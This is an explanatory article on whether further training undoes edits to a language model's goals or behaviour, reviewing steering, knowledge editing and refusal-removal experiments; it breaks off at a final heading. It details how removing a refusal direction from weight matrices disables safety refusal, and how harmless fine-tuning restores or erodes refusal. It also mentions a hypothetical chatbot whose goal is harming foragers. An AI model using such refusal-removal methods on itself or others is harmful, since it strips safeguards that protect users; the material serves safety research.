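# Whether training pressure undoes edits to an AI model's goals when its weights are frozen or still learning

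## Edits to a model's goals and the worry that training undoes them

An internal goal edit is a direct change to an AI model's network, meant to alter what the model pursues. Developers normally shape a model's aims from the outside, by training it on examples and rewards and then checking how it behaves. AI safety researchers worry that a goal edit might not last. If it makes the model worse at what its developers trained it to do, further training could bring the old behaviour back. How serious this is depends on whether the model is trained again after the edit, and many models do no further learning once the public is using them.

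### What training changes

Weights are the numbers a network learns in training and reuses for every input. Activations are the intermediate values it computes again for each input, layer by layer, to produce an output. In a large language model, the input is text and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the loss to the height of the ground and the weights to a position on it. To find a low point in the dark, one can set down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Each roll corresponds to a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest:

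θᵢ → θᵢ − ε ∂J/∂θᵢ

Gradient descent changes each weight θᵢ by −ε ∂J/∂θᵢ, where J is the loss and the learning rate ε sets how large each step is. For small ε, each step lowers the loss by roughly ε times the squared length of the gradient. Training may also settle at a local minimum that is not the lowest possible loss. The update does not depend on the weights' earlier values. If someone edits a network and training resumes, the next step depends on the data and on the slope at the new weights, so the old behaviour can be expected to return only if it lowers the loss.

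Fine-tuning trains a network further after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer) and many continual learning methods as gradient updates to a single shared set of weights. Because the weights are shared, fine-tuning for one purpose can disturb an edit made for another.

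In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. If a prompt lists a few words with their opposites, the model will usually supply the opposite of the next word. A new conversation without those examples starts from the same weights.

### Ways of editing a network

Activation steering adds or removes a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer for each, and subtracted one set from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model worked on a new prompt. The unsteered model had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but the steered model continued it with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small language model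 GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Steering doesn't change the weights, and its effect stops when the additions stop. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) treats selected activations as temporary control inputs to a frozen model.

One pair of words gives a rough direction, and researchers often average over many prompts instead. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use one set of prompts, D⁺, that elicits a behaviour and another, D⁻, that does not. For brevity, the first set asks for very short answers and the second draws out long ones. They record the activation vector h(x) at the last token of each prompt x and take the difference of the two means:

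v = (mean of h(x) over D⁺) − (mean of h(x) over D⁻), and d = v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector d in the same direction. The number dᵀh measures how much of an activation h lies along d. Subtracting d(dᵀh) from h gives h′ = h − d(dᵀh), which has no component along d and is otherwise the same as h.

Embedded steering writes such a change into the weights, so that nothing has to be done at run time. The algebra is short. Several of a language model's weight matrices add their output to a running vector that later layers read. If W is one of these matrices and z is the vector that feeds into it, its contribution is Wz. Taking out the part along d gives Wz − d dᵀWz, which equals (W − d dᵀW)z. One can therefore compute a new matrix once and store it in place of the old one:

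W′ = W − d dᵀW

Since d has length one, dᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrix writes nothing along d for any z. If d pointed along the first coordinate, the edit would set the first row of W to zero. Multiplying d dᵀW by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens a behaviour without removing it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the behaviour, but only where the activations already have some component along d. Turner and colleagues add a constant that does not depend on the activations, so no change to W reproduces it.

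A knowledge edit is a targeted weight change that replaces one stored fact with another. A standard example, also used in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023), changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) describes a common family of methods that make such edits in two steps. With the weights held fixed, gradient descent first searches for an activation vector at one chosen token and layer that would lead the remaining layers to give the new answer. A second computation then changes the weights of selected layers so that the original query produces that vector. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), such methods restrict the update to few weights or few directions to avoid changing anything else the model does.

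Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove specified knowledge or abilities from a model. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical chatbot whose developers have overwritten every fact it held about poisonous mushrooms. If the chatbot had the goal of harming foragers, it could still use general knowledge to praise wild mushrooms and dismiss the danger. Removing the facts would not change the goal, so the post expresses doubt that editing facts can align a model.

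In a newer method, "weight-space programming", a language model reads and rewrites another network's weights from a plain-language specification, without formulas of this kind. MIT's computer science laboratory introduced the term in November 2026. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, repaired a failing driving policy for a simulated car in one reply by changing 3.5% of the policy's weights. The edited networks are small controllers, much smaller than a language model.

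### What it would mean to edit a goal

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed that developers "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that a trained AI contains an internal concept matching what its developers want it to aim at, such as the user's intention, and a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach many different targets. Researchers would find both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the problem of a system ending up with a different objective from the one its developers chose, though not the problem of choosing a good objective. Wentworth added that developers would probably have to repeat the retargeting during training, since a misaligned AI might otherwise emerge before they retargeted it.

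The second assumption drew most of the doubt. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic argued that the chess program Stockfish searches quickly because it uses shortcuts that only help it win games. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. In a separate exchange, another commenter objected that the shortcuts that speed up a search are specific to its setting and goal. Wentworth replied that many of them depend on the environment and carry over from one goal to another. For example, straight-line distance helps in a maze wherever the exit is. If the critics are right, a goal is spread across a network's learned shortcuts, and there may be no single place to edit it.

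Evidence from small networks falls somewhere between the two positions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) tracked the cheese's position. They set just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5. Without any retraining, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

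Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network. On 13 by 13 mazes, a score for how readily the network took the path to a chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either. One could also describe the edit as giving the network a false location for the cheese without changing its tendency to seek cheese.

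*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) later examined a different agent, a network of about 5 million weights that plays a survival game resembling Minecraft. In this agent, steering activations along directions that predicted its next achievement or next item did not make it pursue other goals, but editing weights worked better. The author fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, and transplanted only the most-changed weights back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to match the fine-tuned copies on the new rewards. The author interpreted these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, and saw no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected toward an arbitrary goal.

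Researchers dispute what a goal edit would change in a large language model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, come closest to a goal edit. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a prompt that listed several programming sub-tasks, and located attention heads (components that copy information from earlier tokens) that carry the next sub-task. They then made 250 of these heads read the task list of a different prompt. In about 94% of cases the model then wrote the other prompt's sub-task, even in another programming language. But these sub-goals come from the prompt, and the model appears to look them up there repeatedly as it writes,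 so this edit differs from changing an aim that training has built into the weights and that persists across prompts.

Edits to large language models have so far changed only stand-ins for lasting goals: refusal of harmful requests, brevity, personas, facts, and now sub-tasks from a prompt. A real goal would presumably influence more of a model's behaviour than any of these, so later training would have more chances to counteract an edit to it. This is a guess that nobody has tested directly.

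### The erosion argument

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives a current version of the worry in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. If the training data call for a concept, the essay argues, then blocking the direction that represents the concept fails in the end, because the model finds another way to express it. That example concerns interference during training. Glass and colleagues describe the counterpart for an edit that is already in the weights: gradient descent might simply return the edited direction to its earlier strength. (In their experiments the behaviour often came back while the edit stayed almost intact.) Spelled out, the erosion argument has four premises:

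1. The edit raises the training loss.
2. Training continues after the edit.
3. The gradient therefore favours the old behaviour.
4. Training takes enough steps to restore it.

The first premise is weaker than it seems. In the maze network's training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" earned nearly the same reward, because the cheese was always near that corner. An edit that swapped one goal for the other would have barely reduced the reward on those mazes, so training on them would have put little pressure on the network to reverse it. The third premise also assumes that later training penalises the edit, which may not be true if the new data or rewards differ from the old. Even if it does, the network may be able to lower the loss without undoing the edit. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

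Deployment bears first on the second premise. If nobody trains the model after the edit, the argument stops there, however much the edit raised the loss. Four settings need separate treatment:

- With frozen weights, the model receives no updates while it is in use, and the second premise is false.
- With periodic retraining, the developer trains a new version at intervals and then replaces the deployed one, so the premise can hold between versions.
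- With online updating, the developer changes the deployed model's weights repeatedly, using data from its live use, and the premise holds throughout.
- With adaptation through context alone, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to its prompt, so the premise holds only if context amounts to an implicit weight update, as some theories propose.

Language models today usually run with frozen weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones, and warns that a model that kept learning could lose its safety training by accident. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds an administrative reason. Safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so they don't cover an updated model. Developers can still improve a deployed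 system through context, without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn this way from feedback in deployment.

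## When a training gradient pushes against an edit

Suppose an edit moves a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + e, where the vector e lists the change to each weight. Training then resumes on some new loss, whose gradient at the current weights is g. One step of gradient descent adds −ηg to the weights, with η as the learning rate, so the displacement from the old weights becomes e − ηg. Measured along e, the step removes this share of the edit:

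η (g · e) / ‖e‖²

The dot product g · e multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The step shrinks the edit if g · e is positive, leaves it alone if g · e is zero, and strengthens it if g · e is negative. For example, if e = (2, 0), g = (0.3, −1) and η is an unrealistically large 0.1, the displacement becomes (1.97, 0.1). Training has undone 1.5% of the edit and also moved the second weight, which the edit never touched. When Glass and colleagues computed the share of the edit undone over whole fine-tuning runs, it never exceeded 0.79%.

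The embedded steering edit W′ = W − d dᵀW has displacement −d dᵀW. When this edit zeroes the first row of W, training undoes it only to the extent that it restores something close to the row's old entries. Training can also fill the row with unrelated numbers, which changes what the matrix writes along d without reversing the edit.

An edit can raise the loss (the first premise of the erosion argument) without the gradient then favouring the old behaviour (the third). The rise in loss equals the average slope along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + e, whereas g is the slope at the end of that line. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, g · e is at least as large as the rise, so the third premise follows from the first as long as later training keeps the same loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so a large edit could carry the weights over a ridge into another valley, where descent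 leads further from θ₀.

### How quickly an edit would decay

In the simplest case where training does oppose the edit, a single number m gives the edit's size, and the loss is (λ/2)m². The constant λ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises as m moves away from zero. The gradient is λm, so each step replaces m with

m − ηλm = (1 − ηλ)m

After n steps, the edit is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its starting size, so its half-life is about ln 2/(ηλ) steps when ηλ is small. With λ = 10, the half-life is about 6,900 steps at η = 0.00001 and about 69,000 at η = 0.000001. If the weights are frozen, η = 0 and the half-life is infinite. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ for an edited goal in a large model. If the learning rate varies during training, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces nη.

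Real fine-tuning can change behaviour much faster than this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Llama-3.1-8B to refuse every harmful request in a benchmark, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples for 25 steps at η = 0.00005. With λ = 10, that much training would shrink m by just over 1%, but the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 0% to between 60% and 86%. The curvature may be far higher in the directions that matter for refusal, or a small displacement may be enough to make the model comply. In either case, how much of an edit remains in the weights does not reliably show how much of the behaviour remains.

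There is some evidence for high curvature. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature separately for each block of the model's weights before they gave the model safety training. The sharpest direction in each block accounted for about 49% of the measured curvature for refusal, compared with 27% for science questions. An edit along such a direction would decay quickly if training opposed it. Along a nearly flat direction with λ = 0.01, an edit's half-life at η = 0.00001 would be about 7 million steps.

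### Noise, weight decay and the optimiser

Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so g varies from step to step. If the errors average out to zero, m still decays at the same rate on average, but it keeps fluctuating around zero. In a perfectly flat direction, nothing pulls m back, so it wanders. Wandering alone seems to do little damage. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that random changes to a network's weights barely affected its performance on an earlier task in image and text classification experiments.

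Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηκ at each step, where κ is a small constant, to keep the weights from growing large. This pulls the weights towards zero, but reversing an edit would require pulling them towards θ₀. If an edit removed a direction from a matrix, weight decay leaves that component at zero. If an edit amplified a direction, weight decay slowly weakens it. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.00001, decay alone would take about 690,000 steps to halve the amplified component.

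The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, matters more. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when gradients are small. Most large models are trained with a variant of Adam, and *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes one variant, AdamW, as the standard choice. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the square of that gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. According to the original paper, *Adam* (2014), rescaling all the gradients therefore leaves the step unchanged, and no weight moves by much more than η at a time.

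Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, describe an approximation in which Adam changes a weight by about −η(2ρ − 1) per step, where ρ is the probability that a batch gives that weight a positive gradient. A gradient that always has the same sign produces a full step of size η, however weak it is, and one that is positive half the time produces no step on average. Suppose an edit has size m = 0.01 and the gradient against it never changes sign. At η = 0.00001, Adam would remove the edit in about 1,000 steps, whether λ were 10 or 0.001. Under plain gradient descent with λ = 0.001, the edit's half-life would be about 69 million steps. Noise narrows this gap. If the noise is 100 times as large as the average gradient, Adam's average step falls to about 0.8% of η. How fast Adam removes an edit therefore depends on how consistently the gradient pushes against it, and hardly at all on the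 gradient's absolute strength.

The dot-product test should strictly use the optimiser's actual step in place of −ηg, and with Adam this can reverse the result. Let e = (1, 1, 1) and g = (10, −1, −1). Then g · e = 8, so gradient descent shrinks the edit. An optimiser that keeps only the signs replaces g with (1, −1, −1), whose dot product with e is −1, so training on the same data strengthens the edit. This case is plausible because *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports that an optimiser using only signs and momentum closed 96% of the performance gap between gradient descent and Adam on a small language model.

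### When training does not oppose an edit

The gradient is an average over training examples, and an example contributes to g · e only if a small change along e would alter the model's loss on it. If developers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then train it on arithmetic, the edited matrices will rarely receive the inputs that retrieve the tower's location. Training will therefore hardly push against the edit.

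When few training examples oppose an edit, the average push against it is weak. In the supervised data that Glass and colleagues used, an estimated 0.1% of examples were refusals. If only those examples opposed an edit that removed refusal, the average push was a thousandth of what a dataset of only refusals would have produced, and the edit's half-life under plain gradient descent would be a thousand times as long. Much of the refusal behaviour still returned within 1,024 steps, so dilution alone does little to protect an edit.

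Training also doesn't push against an edit if the edited behaviour fits the data as well as the old behaviour did. The loss is then flat along e, as it nearly was between seeking the cheese and seeking the corner in the maze network's training. This may be common for goals, since a model with the goal of helping its user and a model with the goal of getting high ratings could give the same answer to most training questions. Replacing one goal with the other would then raise the loss only on the few questions where their answers differ.

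Most published measurements compare two gradients rather than a gradient and an edit. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) between the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task and the gradient of a safety loss. A negative cosine means that a step that helps the task makes the model less safe. The cosine was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative dot products in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. Both results can hold, because values scattered around an average near zero are negative about half the time.

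These near-zero averages are less reassuring than they seem. If safety training has brought the safety loss to a minimum, its gradient there is zero, so no small step looks harmful to first order, and any damage shows up only in the curvature of the loss.

### How behaviour can return through other weights

In the one-dimensional example, the only way to lower the loss is to shrink m. With two weights, there can be more than one way. Suppose a model's output is the product ab, with a = 6 and b = 1, and the target output in the training data is 6. An edit cuts a to 3, which halves the output. Raising either weight would now lower the loss, but the output is three times as sensitive to b as to a. If training minimises the squared error in very small steps, it ends near a = 3.35 and b = 1.79, where the output is 6 again but only 12% of the edit has been undone. The gradient is then zero, so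 more training on the same data would leave the rest of the edit in place. Judging by the one-dimensional example, we would have expected a to climb back to 6, because g · e was positive just after the edit.

Infinitely many pairs of a and b give an output of 6, and a large network has far more ways to vary its weights without changing its output. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that curvature in neural networks typically concentrates in a few directions and that most others are almost flat. Training can therefore restore a behaviour at many different weight settings, and nothing steers it towards the one from before the edit.

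Springer and colleagues also show why a dot product of zero at the start may not stay zero. Write t for the learning rate times the number of steps, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Early in training, the weights have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g

If g · e = 0, the first term doesn't affect the edit, but the second can still have a component along e because the direction of steepest descent turns as the weights move. In their theory, safety depends on a few sharp directions. Movement into those directions grows with t², and harm grows with the square of that movement, so harm grows with t⁴. Early in fine-tuning, doubling the amount of training could cause 16 times as much harm.

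The theory assumes that the model starts out optimal on every safety skill and that the curvature bends the path into the sensitive directions. Experiments on two small language models supported the claim that safety depends on a few sharp directions, but measuring the bending directly would have taken too much computation. For an edit, the sign of the second term determines whether it moves the weights back along e or further out. The theory predicts damage to a behaviour, but it doesn't predict that the previous behaviour will return.

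### The comparison with catastrophic forgetting

Several papers, including *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), treat the loss of safety behaviour under fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) measures this forgetting by how much more often a model misbehaves after training on reasoning tasks. If this view is right, decades of work on forgetting would be relevant to the erosion argument.

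Peng and colleagues propose a mechanism for how training on a new task makes a network forget an earlier one. They trained networks on two tasks in turn and compared the second round of weight changes with the directions in which the first task's loss rises most sharply. Nearly 10% of the change fell along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, and the overlap appeared even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of text. The researchers attribute the overlap to the first round of training, which leaves weight matrices that pass signals mainly along a few directions, so later gradients fall along those directions too. An estimate based on the loss's slope alone captured little of the forgetting, while one that included curvature captured most of the early rise in loss. An edit that researchers compute by hand has not shaped the network in this way, so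 later training may disrupt it less than it would a trained behaviour.

This mechanism doesn't require the new data to oppose the old behaviour, and the loss of refusal doesn't seem to either. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, then fine-tuned on the 100 that resembled them least. The share of unsafe answers still rose to 53–55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the least similar examples raised it to 62–71%. A model can lose a good deal of safety without conflict between gradients, although such conflict affects how much it loses.

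Guo and colleagues found that the model still represented the signal to refuse, but that a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers, so they do not regard the early loss as ordinary forgetting. General knowledge suffered less than refusal, but in one version of the model, accuracy on a broad knowledge test still fell from 66% to 52% after 100 examples and to 31% after 5,000. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. This quick recovery matters for the fourth premise: if an edit suppresses a behaviour without destroying the mechanism that produces it, a few examples of the old behaviour might bring it back.

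Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, argue that training examples with unusually large gradients cause both forgetting and the loss of safety. They fine-tuned three models on a series of tasks, with and without these examples. Leaving them out made all three models safer but reduced forgetting only in Qwen3, the only model that had forgotten much with them included. The other two had become much less safe while forgetting almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism. A standard remedy for forgetting, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, cut unsafe answers from 37% to 17% in Qwen2.5 but only from 44% to 40% in Llama-3.1.

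The same paper comes close to applying the dot-product test to a real change in behaviour. Bach and colleagues treated safety training as the displacement e and compared the gradients of harmless examples with −e, the direction back to the model's weights before that training. They found positive cosines in parts of the last layer and took this as a sign that fine-tuning reverses safety training. But a descent step moves against the gradient, so by their definitions a positive cosine means that those weights move further from the earlier model. The cosines were negative in some parts of Llama's last layer, and the middle layers showed almost no alignment. The models' outputs were clearer evidence of reversal, since training on large-gradient examples brought behaviour closer to that of the original pretrained model than training on moderate-gradient examples did.

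*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) finds that models under further training tend to keep what they learned from their huge pretraining data and forget what they learned from the much smaller alignment data, and that this tendency grows with model size. The paper did not test this systematically across all of pretraining and alignment. None of these experiments involved an edited goal, but if the pattern extends to internal edits, a goal that a model had pursued through most of its training could resurface even when the new data do not reward it. Forgetting could also weaken the edited goal without restoring the old one.

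## How behaviour returns while the edit stays in the weights

Glass and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of whether embedded steering survives ordinary fine-tuning. They made two edits to five open, instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed or weakened a direction that drives refusal, and the other strengthened a direction for brief answers. They then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models and examined their behaviour and weights.

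Removing refusal makes a model less safe, because the edited model answers harmful requests that the original declined. Glass and colleagues chose refusal because earlier work had studied it closely and it is easy to measure. When refusal comes back in their experiment, the model becomes safer but the edit has failed. The same failure would be dangerous if a developer had edited out a harmful tendency instead.

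### What happened to the behaviour

One copy of each edited model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The training took 1,024 steps and used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. An estimated 0.1% of the examples were refusals, or about one for every four batches (260 in total). A second copy went through about 420 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the model's own answers, rating harmful ones low. Neither dataset contained much that contradicted brevity.

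The refusal rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts that a model declined, as judged by another language model. Answer length is the average number of tokens in replies to 300 prompts that invite a long explanation but ask for a very brief one.

| Model | Refusal, original → edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Answer length, original → edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
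|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 → 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 82.2 → 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 169.8 → 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 → 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 129.6 → 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 → 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 30.8 → 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 126.5 → 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 0.90 → 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 107.8 → 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

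To compare models, the researchers computed how much of each edit's effect survived, which they call behavioural preservation:

P = (original − fine-tuned) / (original − edited)

P is 1 if the whole effect survived and 0 if the behaviour returned to its original level. For refusal in Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, P is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01), or 0.47. On average, supervised fine-tuning preserved 31% of the refusal edit's effect and 73% of the brevity edit's, while reinforcement learning preserved 98% and 103%, respectively.

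The averages hide large differences between models. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of the refusal edit's effect that remained ranged from 56% in Llama-3-8B to −4% in SOLAR, which refused slightly more often than before the edit. The brevity edit kept its full effect or more in all three Llama models, but only 29% in Qwen and none in SOLAR. Qwen's percentage makes the change look larger than it was, because the edit had shortened its answers by only 14 tokens and fine-tuning added back about 10.

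Glass and colleagues also fine-tuned unedited copies of the models. Supervised fine-tuning raised their average refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.94, well above the edited models' 0.61 after the same training. Even in SOLAR, where P suggests that nothing survived, the edited copy refused 62% of harmful prompts and the unedited copy 79%. After reinforcement learning, answers averaged 95.9 tokens for unedited models and 59.4 for edited ones, so the edit accounts for most of the brevity there. The published controls don't cover answer length after supervised fine-tuning, so some of the changes in that column may come from the training data rather than the edit.

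### What happened to the weights

The researchers' first measure of the weights, vector recovery, compares how strongly the edited matrices write along the steering direction d at each stage:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

ρ is 0 if the matrices write along d no more strongly than just after the edit, and 1 if they have regained their original strength. Over 20 runs (five models, two edits and two kinds of training), ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, 69% of the behavioural effect disappeared while ρ averaged 0.010.

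Even these small values can overstate how much of the edit training undid. Suppose an edit zeroes a row that held (3, 4), and training then changes it to (−0.04, 0.03). The new row is 1% as long as the old one, so ρ is 0.01. But the two rows are at right angles, so training has restored none of the old row. The dot-product test avoids this problem. Applied to the total change over each run, it shows that training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and never more than 0.79%. Training changed the matrices almost three times as much along d as along random directions. But in the six runs where the edit had removed d completely, the new entries had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the ones the edit had removed.

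Vector recovery and behavioural recovery were not significantly correlated (r = 0.23, n = 20, p = 0.32). With only 20 runs, r would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. The run with the largest vector recovery, SOLAR's refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, also had the largest behavioural recovery. The small size of the vector recovery is stronger evidence that behaviour can return while the edit stays in the weights, because it is hard to see how reversing less than 1% of an edit could bring back all of the behaviour.

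That still leaves open whether the returning behaviour depends on d. Removing d from the fine-tuned model a second time would test this. Glass and colleagues expect that the model would keep refusing, but they did not run the test. They also measured only the matrices they edited, so they would have missed changes elsewhere in the network that compensate for the edit.

### What this does to the erosion argument

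The erosion argument predicted the behaviour fairly well in the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning. The training data pushed weakly against the edit, and much of the old behaviour came back. But gradient descent did not bring it back by gradually wearing the edit away. If training kept removing 0.79% of an edit every 1,024 steps, it would need about 90,000 steps to remove half of it, whereas SOLAR's refusal rate returned to its original level within the first 1,024 steps.

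Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works. A developer using the reversal measure would have found at least 99% of the edit intact in every run, including the one where Qwen refused 86% of harmful prompts. Glass and colleagues recommend testing behaviour again after any further training. They also suspect that once a behaviour has returned by another route, repeating the edit along the same direction would not help, so developers would have to look for a new direction in the fine-tuned model.

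The contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the two used different data, and supervised fine-tuning also had ten times the learning rate and more than twice as many steps. Glass and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the difference to the training method, though there are separate reasons why reinforcement learning might spare an edit. They also didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, so the experiment doesn't show how the loss of an edit's effect grows with the amount of opposing data.

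Data that oppose an edit may be hard to recognise. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that had unlearned certain facts and then went through harmless fine-tuning. The facts came back after training on texts about other subjects in the same sentence form, but not after training on texts about the same people or things in a different format. A developer who screened fine-tuning data only by topic would miss the texts that brought the facts back.

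### Where another route could come from

Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusal returned. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, suggested that fine-tuning develops "alternate pathways", but the evidence for them is indirect. Training might have strengthened components that could already produce refusals, or built new ones.

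Some networks contain backup components that take over without any training. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), researchers disabled the main circuit for a task (the components that carry it out) in frozen models such as GPT-2 small, and other components that had mattered little became important. Refusal seems to lack a backup this effective. The edited models in Glass and colleagues' experiment refused only 6% of harmful prompts before further training. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, likewise found that removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in four models, although refusal involves several features.

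Training can turn a backup component into a main one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". After three epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on this task, one backup attention head was copying the correct name as the main heads do. Its contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. In another experiment, the researchers damaged the mechanism by training the model on wrong names, then retrained it on correct ones. The original mechanism formed again, with no sign of a new one replacing it.

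A behaviour can also move to other parts of a network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, took small models that recognised names in text and zeroed the half of their neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously represented something similar. This experiment and the one on GPT-2 small both retrained the model on the task it had lost, which is far stronger pressure than one refusal in a thousand examples.

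Coalson and Hong showed that a model can learn new mechanisms for refusal. They found a refusal direction, blocked it at every layer, trained the model to refuse anyway, and repeated this with all the earlier directions blocked. The resulting models had several directions that could each produce refusal independently. However, this training used 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, about 20 times as many refusals as in Glass and colleagues' data. It also blocked the old directions throughout, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can make the model use them again.

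Reuse seems more likely to explain why refusal returned, because about 260 examples are very few for building a mechanism from nothing. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) offers some support for this in models that learned simple copying tasks. When researchers trained these models to refuse one of the tasks, refusal relied on the components that had mattered most after pretraining.

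Editing a fact also seems to leave the original fact in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied two common editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a single mask that sets 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights to zero, depending on the model and method. The mask made the model prefer the original fact again for 68% to 82% of edits that were not used to train the mask. Zeroing weights does not return them to their earlier values, so the original fact must have survived elsewhere in the network.

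Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and that later layers attend to it too much, which suppresses the old fact. Later training could bring the old fact back just by weakening that attention, without changing the edited weights. The experiment didn't test whether ordinary fine-tuning does this, and the decay of knowledge edits under further training is a separate question.

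### A case where training did reverse the edit

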